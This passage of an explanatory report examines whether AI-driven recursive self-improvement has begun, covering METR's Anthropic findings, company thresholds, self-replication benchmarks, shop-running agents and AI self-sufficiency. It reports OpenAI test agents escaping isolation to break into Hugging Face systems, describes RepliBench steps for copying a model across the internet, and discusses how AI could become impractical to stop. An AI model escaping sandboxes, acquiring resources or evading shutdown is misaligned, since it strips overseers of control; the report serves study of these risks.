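That seems too pessimistic for a fivefold speed-up. Suppose the old pace and the new pace each have an error of that size, and the errors are independent. If the measured speed-up were fivefold, the true one would be roughly 2.2 to 11 times. Observers could be fairly confident that progress had accelerated, but not that it had accelerated fivefold. If the measured speed-up were twofold, the true one would be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.5 times, so progress might not have accelerated at all. Anthropic's lower threshold gives an earlier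 warning, but it is harder to tell when a company has crossed it.

The real uncertainty may be larger, because a few months of data would give a rougher estimate than the years of data Epoch used. Also, according to the critique, many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the safety report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. Outside evaluators, including government institutes, had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

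Anthropic has rules for outside review of its risk reports, including how to select reviewers and what access to give them. Outside reviewers would make it harder for a company to ignore inconvenient results, but they would still depend on the company's records to work out how much of the research AI had done.

An argument over OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows how much room a company has to interpret its own rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) described the reaction after OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and attacked another company. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gave an attacker deep control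 of an operating system. The experts disagreed even though the event had already happened and the cybersecurity threshold is more detailed than the one for self-improvement.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar protection. The critique calls this an escape hatch, though it acknowledges that conditions apply. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude, by its own assessment, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

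The leading indicator is meant to give earlier notice than months of measured acceleration, but OpenAI specifies no test for a superhuman research scientist. The critique proposes one that an independent body could apply, based on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Development would stop when the horizon reached two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading AI conference. With the horizon doubling about every three and a half months, the critique estimated that this would take around two years.

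That threshold has the advantage of being a number fixed in advance, and a model could reach it before research visibly accelerated. But evaluators would need a set of tasks that each take people two months, and a reliable way to grade the results.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different approach in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that AI companies would set shared thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. A score of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI wants the first threshold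 to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

An evaluator could measure perplexity before a company released a model, without estimating how fast research had gone in 2024 or how much of it AI had done. But a model built entirely by people could have the same score as one built entirely by other models. A limit based on perplexity might therefore restrain an intelligence explosion, but no one could tell from the score whether one had begun.

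## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their AI models to help build the next ones, so their research is the closest real counterpart to the process the proposal describes. In 2026 both companies published figures on how much of the work AI does, and METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much faster the company's progress had become. AI's share of the work is a separate question from how much faster progress has become. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI can take part in a growing share of the research without starting a sustained process of improvement.

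### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff once used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Coding agents later began writing and editing whole files, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes. Anthropic says that in May 2026 its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

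That share measures only who wrote the code, and research may not go any faster if Claude writes what people used to write. The amount of code is better evidence of speed, and it has grown too. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

Eight times the code yields less than eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. If code and everything else matter equally, so that a researcher's output rises with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code would give about 2.8 times the output. All of the several standard economic models Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree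 with his conclusion.

Even if each researcher's output really doubled, the company's pace would not necessarily double. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview, according to a summary on gentic.news. Such answers are poor evidence of how much AI helps. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

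In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The scale grades work by how far AI has taken it over, and "leads" corresponds to a level called AL4, at which people still supervise the work, so the 26% was not done without people. Claude may also have done a great deal of the work in the other 74%.

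Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. A model that overestimates its contribution could inflate the figures, though a constant bias is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A bias that changed over time could explain it, for instance if agents began describing their work more confidently and the rating model rated their contribution higher as a result. Anthropic could check by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

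### OpenAI's automated research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its measurements support the claim, but it doesn't specify what score a system must reach to count as an intern, so outsiders have no threshold to check the claim against. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

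The post shows how much researchers had come to rely on agents. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. In May, agents had still run for less total time than people worked.

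An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to that total as one that solves the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and doesn't mean that agents could replace three researchers for every one on the staff. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too.

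Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over about six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier sorted the sessions, and OpenAI counted success only where it could determine how a task had ended. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but an agent that needs several corrections to succeed saves less time than its success rate suggests.

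The most convincing evidence in the post is a change in behaviour, which doesn't depend on anyone's ratings. Researchers were posting fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knew, they had not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. In technical support, at least, agents had taken over work that people used to do.

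### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

For the main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

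Based on that calculation and other evidence, METR concluded overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said the speedup might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR says it is confident that the computing power used for training did not start to grow faster, which would have been the obvious alternative explanation for models improving faster. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Researchers told METR that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

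Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's chat system, where users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. The difference between 12 and 2 also shows that an individual's estimate reveals little about the pace of a whole company.

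METR warns that the measured speed-up may exaggerate the real improvement, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

A single jump can also look like an acceleration. If models normally gain 10 points a year and one discovery adds 5 more, progress that year is 1.5 times as fast as usual, but it returns to normal the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR included three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on a few recent models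 that the public cannot test.

Critics also questioned METR's explanation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training doesn't fully answer this, because a company also buys computing power for experiments and for running its AI agents. If Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of Claude, the resulting progress comes from both the AI and the money that pays for the copies. These two causes have different implications for whether progress would keep accelerating if the spending stopped growing.

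METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and found no evidence that any would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

Readers can check very little of the argument because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

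Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

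### Whether METR contradicts Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Such a doubling is roughly the threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's finding of "about twice" six weeks later is compatible with this result, although the two appear to conflict.

The estimates cover different models. Mowshowitz reports that the September card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, estimated 1.7 times. METR says its own figure is higher because it added data from unreleased models.

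METR's figure of 1.9 also includes acceleration from every cause, while the policy counts only AI's contribution. The extra progress is 0.9 of the old pace, and the 80% of that attributed to AI is 0.72. On METR's central estimates, AI has therefore raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which falls short of a doubling. The same calculation gives 2.6, well above the threshold, at the top of METR's overall range (a threefold pace) and 1.24 at the bottom.

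METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

The evidence does not settle whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the report and the policy that it seemed to have. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the definition, in a filing for its planned share offering.

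### Agents with unpublished research questions

The generality condition requires AI to be able to do every kind of research task, and progress that doubles with AI as an assistant doesn't show that it can. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test, examining whether agents could handle questions with no fixed score to improve.

They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The people judging the agents had spent months on the same questions.

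Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, computing power for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as if they were conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 (rejection) and the other a 1 (strong rejection).

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

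The research started with reasonable ideas but went badly. The authors found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own. But the persona agent, which had planned about 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five hours. After a few failed attempts to build a detector, the other agent decided to argue that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap".

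Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and their own reviewing program rejected every draft. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A person whose paper was rejected with a day and that much money left would probably have tried a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the first scaffold had caused the poor results. This agent had the opposite budget problem and ran out of money in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agents had mostly made artificial ones, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new.

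The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the project's leading researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was imminent. The researchers also could not properly test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The result is good evidence that two widely used models lacked generality in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the unreleased models that METR examined a few months later.

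It also conflicts with a more favorable measure from Anthropic, which reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks its staff gave it in May, up 50 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model judged those sessions. A task can also be open-ended without requiring a new scientific result.

If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to produce more of it. The agents' reviewers correctly rejected both papers, but because both were bad, the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected any paper they were given. A fairer test would include good papers too.

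Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up substantially even though Claude still lacked this kind of generality. A speed-up driven mostly by AI therefore doesn't require it. A lasting explosion may require it, depending on how much the remaining human work slows everything else.

### How strong the feedback loop is

A one-time doubling of the pace is different from progress that keeps speeding itself up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that better AI keeps accelerating progress even if the company adds no staff or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger condition that capabilities reach infinity in a finite time.

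They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, one can follow a single extra point around it:

1. The better model raises the company's research effort by some percentage, which is the number nobody knows.
2. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 1% of extra effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, which amounts to a returns parameter *r* of 1.
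3. More efficient algorithms produce a better model. Each 1% of extra efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point.

The loop sustains itself if the original point produces at least one more point. That requires research effort to rise by about 15% in the first step, because 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported with Mythos Preview. The models had improved by 16 points since the launch of Claude Code, when the benefit of AI was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower.

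At 9%, one extra point leads to just under 0.6 of a point more, which leads to about 0.34, and so on. The gains shrink, as they do in Chalmers's example, and the total levels off at about 2.4 points. A loop can therefore be too weak to sustain itself and still more than double the pace of progress from hiring people and buying chips, so METR's result and the 9% estimate are compatible.

The threshold could be lower or higher than 15%, a figure that assumes algorithms become three times as efficient every year. One of the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But OpenAI reported in July that coding agents' share of its research computing power had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing that much faster, each unit of it produces less progress than they assumed,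 and the threshold is higher.

An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think each point's effect is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times on the figures above. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and says he may be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

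According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, he expects each gain in capability to speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration to take exponentially more money and computing power. As of September, he saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated.

METR's report is the best reply to Naam because it found the acceleration that Naam could not see in public data. It also allows a rough estimate of how close the loop is to sustaining itself. If each point from other sources eventually becomes *s* points, the loop returns 1 − 1/*s* of every point that enters it. AI is estimated to have raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times the old one, which implies a return of about 0.4. The loop would need to be about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself,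 or somewhat less if recent models have not yet had their full effect.

Naam could still be right, however. At the bottom of METR's uncertainty range, the loop would need to be about five times stronger, which matches the lower end of his estimate. An acceleration is also compatible with his argument about diminishing returns, because a company can speed up progress for a while by spending more, even as the work gets harder. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last.

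Progress could also come in a spurt. AI helps most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making programs run faster. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up, perhaps dramatically, and then stall until AI could improve the other process. A lack of generality could therefore end an intelligence explosion after it had started.

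The index could miss such a stall for a time, because it measures the kind of task that AI improves fastest. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a different test for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help build another that is better at improving AI, meaning that the new system needs less work for a similar advance or gets further on the same resources, and this must continue from one system to the next. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a measurement of this. A laboratory could try the test by giving successive models the same research problem and budget, then comparing the improvements they achieve.

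### Carrying out research and choosing it

Both companies still leave the direction of self-modification largely to people. OpenAI says people there still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. The Indian Express reports that human researchers also remain in control of the process at Anthropic.

OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, from deciding what to do through designing, building, running and analysing experiments to reporting the findings. Between January and August the amount of text rose in every category, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. This measure understates decisions because a decision can be one sentence long while the program that carries it out fills many pages, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made all the plans.

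Anthropic tested judgement more directly by comparing Claude's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's choice. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from about 50% for the models of 2025. But choosing well at each step doesn't guarantee a good project. The agents that attempted the unpublished questions made many sensible local decisions, such as rerunning a doubtful experiment, while pursuing an approach they should have dropped.

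According to Anthropic's post, people's remaining advantage is in choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. Gentic.news reports that the company thinks AI will probably make research far more efficient while people still set the direction of that research. If the feedback loop became strong enough under that arrangement, an intelligence explosion could begin without AI directing itself.

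People also decide whether the work should continue, and they don't need any agent's consent. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same weekend OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI had already paused some training after a security incident in July.

However, people can keep formal authority after they have lost real control. A manager who approves every training run an AI system recommends, based on the system's own analysis, has the final say but makes few of the decisions. Companies could detect this by recording how often people reject an AI system's proposals and testing some of the rejected ones anyway. If people almost never rejected a proposal, or if the rejected proposals usually turned out better than what people chose instead, self-direction would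 have begun to pass to the AI before anyone announced it.

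## Tests of whether an AI system can obtain and keep its own resources

Anthropic and OpenAI supply the computers, electricity and money that their AI systems use in research. According to the proposal, an intelligence explosion requires a system that controls these resources itself. Researchers have tested parts of that ability separately, some by checking whether a model could set up copies of itself on other computers and others by letting a model run a shop.

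### Three degrees of control

AI systems can differ widely in how much they depend on people. At one extreme, a system uses only what its owner provides, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A more independent system obtains resources that its owner never approved, for instance by renting a server with money it earned on its own. At the other extreme, a system keeps itself going with no human help at all, which would require it to run power stations and make replacement chips.

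The proposal requires roughly the middle degree. Resources from an owner don't qualify, since the owner can withdraw them. The system doesn't have to do without people altogether, because it can depend on people in general without depending on any one of them. No single farmer can close down a supermarket chain, even though the chain doesn't grow its own wheat. An AI system that earned its own money and could rent computers from dozens of companies would be in a similar position, unless they all refused at once.

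A system must keep resources as well as obtain them. If it gains access to a server but the owner notices and switches the server off the same day, it hasn't met the condition.

### Copying itself onto other computers

In spring 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 evaluations, which cover four abilities:

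- obtaining the model's weights
- obtaining computing power
- setting up a copy on that computing power
- keeping the copy's access to it

The benchmark's tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

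The leading models did best on the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to set up copies and keep them running. This suggests they were better at obtaining resources than at keeping them.

AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. A model's average score can be much higher than its chance of doing that. For example, a model with a 90% chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 30% chance of completing each of the last two would average 60%, but its chance of completing all four would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 7%.

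That 7% chance of success would be less reassuring if the model could keep trying, because thirty independent attempts would give it about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection the difficult steps provide therefore depends on whether somebody notices the failures and stops the attempts.

RepliBench measures models' ability to copy themselves, but AISI reported no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. The tested models were more than a year old by late 2026. As of October 26, AISI's blog listed no newer self-replication score, although in March the institute had released a benchmark of whether AI agents can break out of isolated test environments.

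### Earning money by running a shop

A copy of an AI system on a rented server can keep running only as long as it can pay the rent. Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs tested a model's ability to earn money by having Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

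Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Staff talked it into selling products, most notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, which let Claudius see what it had paid for each item and compare suppliers' prices online. The business also opened in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

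Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures that people imposed. It made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering customers. It also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour.

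Claudius made a profit but did not control the money. Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to make payments, so that it had to check with a person before every purchase. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals.

Claudius was also poor at keeping control of its business, which it would have to do to keep its resources. While Claudius was running a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee persuaded it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff named Mihir was the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

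Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, so they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Omohundro's argument suggests that a system with the goal of making money would hold on to it, but Claudius gave it away. Training may have unintentionally counteracted that tendency, or the models may have been bad at business.

Andon Labs gave its agents more freedom in 2026. NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that an agent named Luna received a budget of $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. The company also opened cafés. When one needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

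An AI system can hire people to do physical work that it can't do itself. But Luna's starting money came from Andon Labs, and someone could cancel its credit card. A stricter test would give an agent a fixed sum with no further funding and charge it the full price of its staff and the model it runs on. If the agent kept operating for a year, it would have shown that it could support itself. The owner would then have to try to close the business to test whether the agent could also support itself without the owner's consent.

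### From paying the rent to training a successor

Even a profitable shop earns very little by the standards of AI development. In one message, Seymour gave Claudius a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and said it had reached $2,649.20. These figures come from an AI agent, not audited accounts, and Seymour understated the remaining gap by $63.55 in the same message. If the shop had met that target every quarter and kept half the revenue, in line with Seymour's rule against margins below 50%, it would have made $30,000 a year.

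OpenAI's figures on its own researchers, the cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine and Sam Altman's 2023 remark that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train give an idea of what that would buy:

| Expense | Cost | Time to earn it at $30,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One day's AI use by one of OpenAI's heaviest users | $7,000 | 12 weeks |
| One full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine | $22,000 | 9 months |
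| Training GPT-4 | More than $100 million | More than 3,300 years |

Growing profits would close the gap sooner than the table implies. If profits doubled every year, the total would pass $100 million in the twelfth year. But few shops grow that fast, and by then the most advanced models would probably cost far more than GPT-4 did.

The gap in electricity is just as wide. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. Running a copy of a model on eight of them would take up to 5.6 kilowatts. Training a successor on 100,000 of them would take up to 70 megawatts, or 12,500 times as much, not counting cooling. A model could therefore pass every test in RepliBench and keep a copy of itself running indefinitely, yet still be far from able to train a better model.

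The resources an AI system has to control depend on which part of itself it changes. A modest business could pay for repeated changes to a scaffold, but training a new model takes the resources of a large company, so a system would first have to acquire resources on that scale to do it alone.

*Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 Foresight Institute essay, concludes that a single human-level AI should take a job as an accountant and spend its salary on better hardware every year, rather than try to improve AI. The essay estimated that about 30,000 people were working on that problem, so one more researcher of human ability would make almost no difference, and the rest of the world would improve the technology faster than the AI could.

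This conclusion depends on treating the AI as one worker. A system that could run a million copies of itself would outnumber the researchers in the essay by more than 30 to one, so it would lose much less by relying on its own work. But a newly independent system would not have the computers to run that many copies.

### When a company pays for everything

The simplest argument against making resource control a condition is that a system inside an AI company doesn't need to earn its first $100 million, because the company supplies the computers. The Foresight Institute essay gives an example in which all 30,000 researchers resign in favour of AI copies of equal ability, and their salaries pay for the servers. If hardware and software each kept improving at the pace of Moore's law, the copies would do the work of about 5 billion people ten years later.

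The copies in this example own nothing, but the calculation would be the same if they owned their servers. The essay treats the result as an upper limit, and the growth is exponential with a constant doubling time.

The usual reply is that whoever pays for an AI system's computers can stop paying. OpenAI's pause in some of its training in 2026 is good evidence that the company still controlled the computers it used. It is weaker evidence that the company could stop a system that was trying to keep running or had already placed copies elsewhere.

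A process that people can stop may still count as an explosion. Fermi's team shut down their reactor in Chicago, but it had still produced a chain reaction. An intelligence explosion could likewise begin and then end because someone cut the power. If we define an intelligence explosion as unstoppable, resource control might be necessary, but only because of that definition.

The power to stop a process is also less useful when the process grows quickly. The neutron level in Fermi's reactor doubled 14 times in 28 minutes, about a 16,000-fold increase, but the team was standing beside the controls. If AI capability doubled every month and a company took three months to notice the problem and agree on what to do, capability would have grown eightfold before anyone acted. The company would also have to be willing to stop, which is harder if its competitors carry on.

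An AI system can become impractical to stop even if it owns nothing. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes an "ecosystem" of AI agents that depend on one another. Nobody can shut it down, because human activity depends on it as heavily as on the internet and the power grid today. The owners of the computers would still have the legal right to switch them off, but doing so would harm the owners too much.

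Takahashi connects resource control with a different outcome, in which a single system gains an advantage that no rival can overcome. The system could do this through an "outward" explosion, by taking control of most of the world's computing power, or through an "inward" explosion, by repeatedly upgrading its own hardware. He relates the technological singularity to the inward kind. On his account, holding most of the world's computers matters much more for dominating everyone else than for starting growth.

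### AI that could outlive its makers

Every process described so far would stop if people stopped working, because somebody has to maintain the power stations and make the chips. In *Self-sufficient AI*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

The population would include the physical equipment that keeps it running. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra explains that the systems might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could make no further gains that way, they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to repair all this equipment and find substitutes for anything that ran out.

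Cotra accepts that her definition depends on what people have actually automated, not just on what an AI is able to do. An AI might be capable of running a power station with robots, but if people were still running it when they died, the electricity could fail before the AI had built the robots it needed. Cotra expects companies to automate each part of AI production soon after it becomes possible, because doing so would be faster and cheaper.

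Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and probably will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gave a median estimate of 50 years. He put the chance of its happening within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robots. Lee argues that robot hands are far clumsier than human ones, and that a robot that breaks down every week is too expensive to replace a worker. As an example, he says the delivery robots he saw on a university campus worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they were not. Cotra thinks the main limitation of humanoid robots is their intelligence, which AI research is improving quickly.

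Lee also doubts that AI systems would know enough. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply depends on the systems having time to experiment before something essential breaks.

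An intelligence explosion does not require self-sufficiency, and Cotra does not claim that it does. She expects that a self-sufficient AI population would train much more capable systems, but leaves this out of her definition to keep the threshold as low as possible. The explosion could also come before self-sufficiency. AI systems that did all the research while people ran the mines and factories could improve very quickly, and might then design robots to replace those people.

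The idea is most useful as a scale, measured by how many people a given population of AI systems needs. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and she wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how the number changes. Lee can imagine an AI directing human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replace them, but he thinks even that arrangement would take tens of millions of people. If the number fell to a few thousand, people could no longer reliably stop the process by refusing to work, because a small group of willing or coerced workers could keep it going.

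## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the question of goals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to computers and data. Why they did this matters for the fourth condition, goal direction, because a system may seek resources either to grow or just to finish a task.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can hack. Each agent receives a program with a specified flaw and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but they got around both restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

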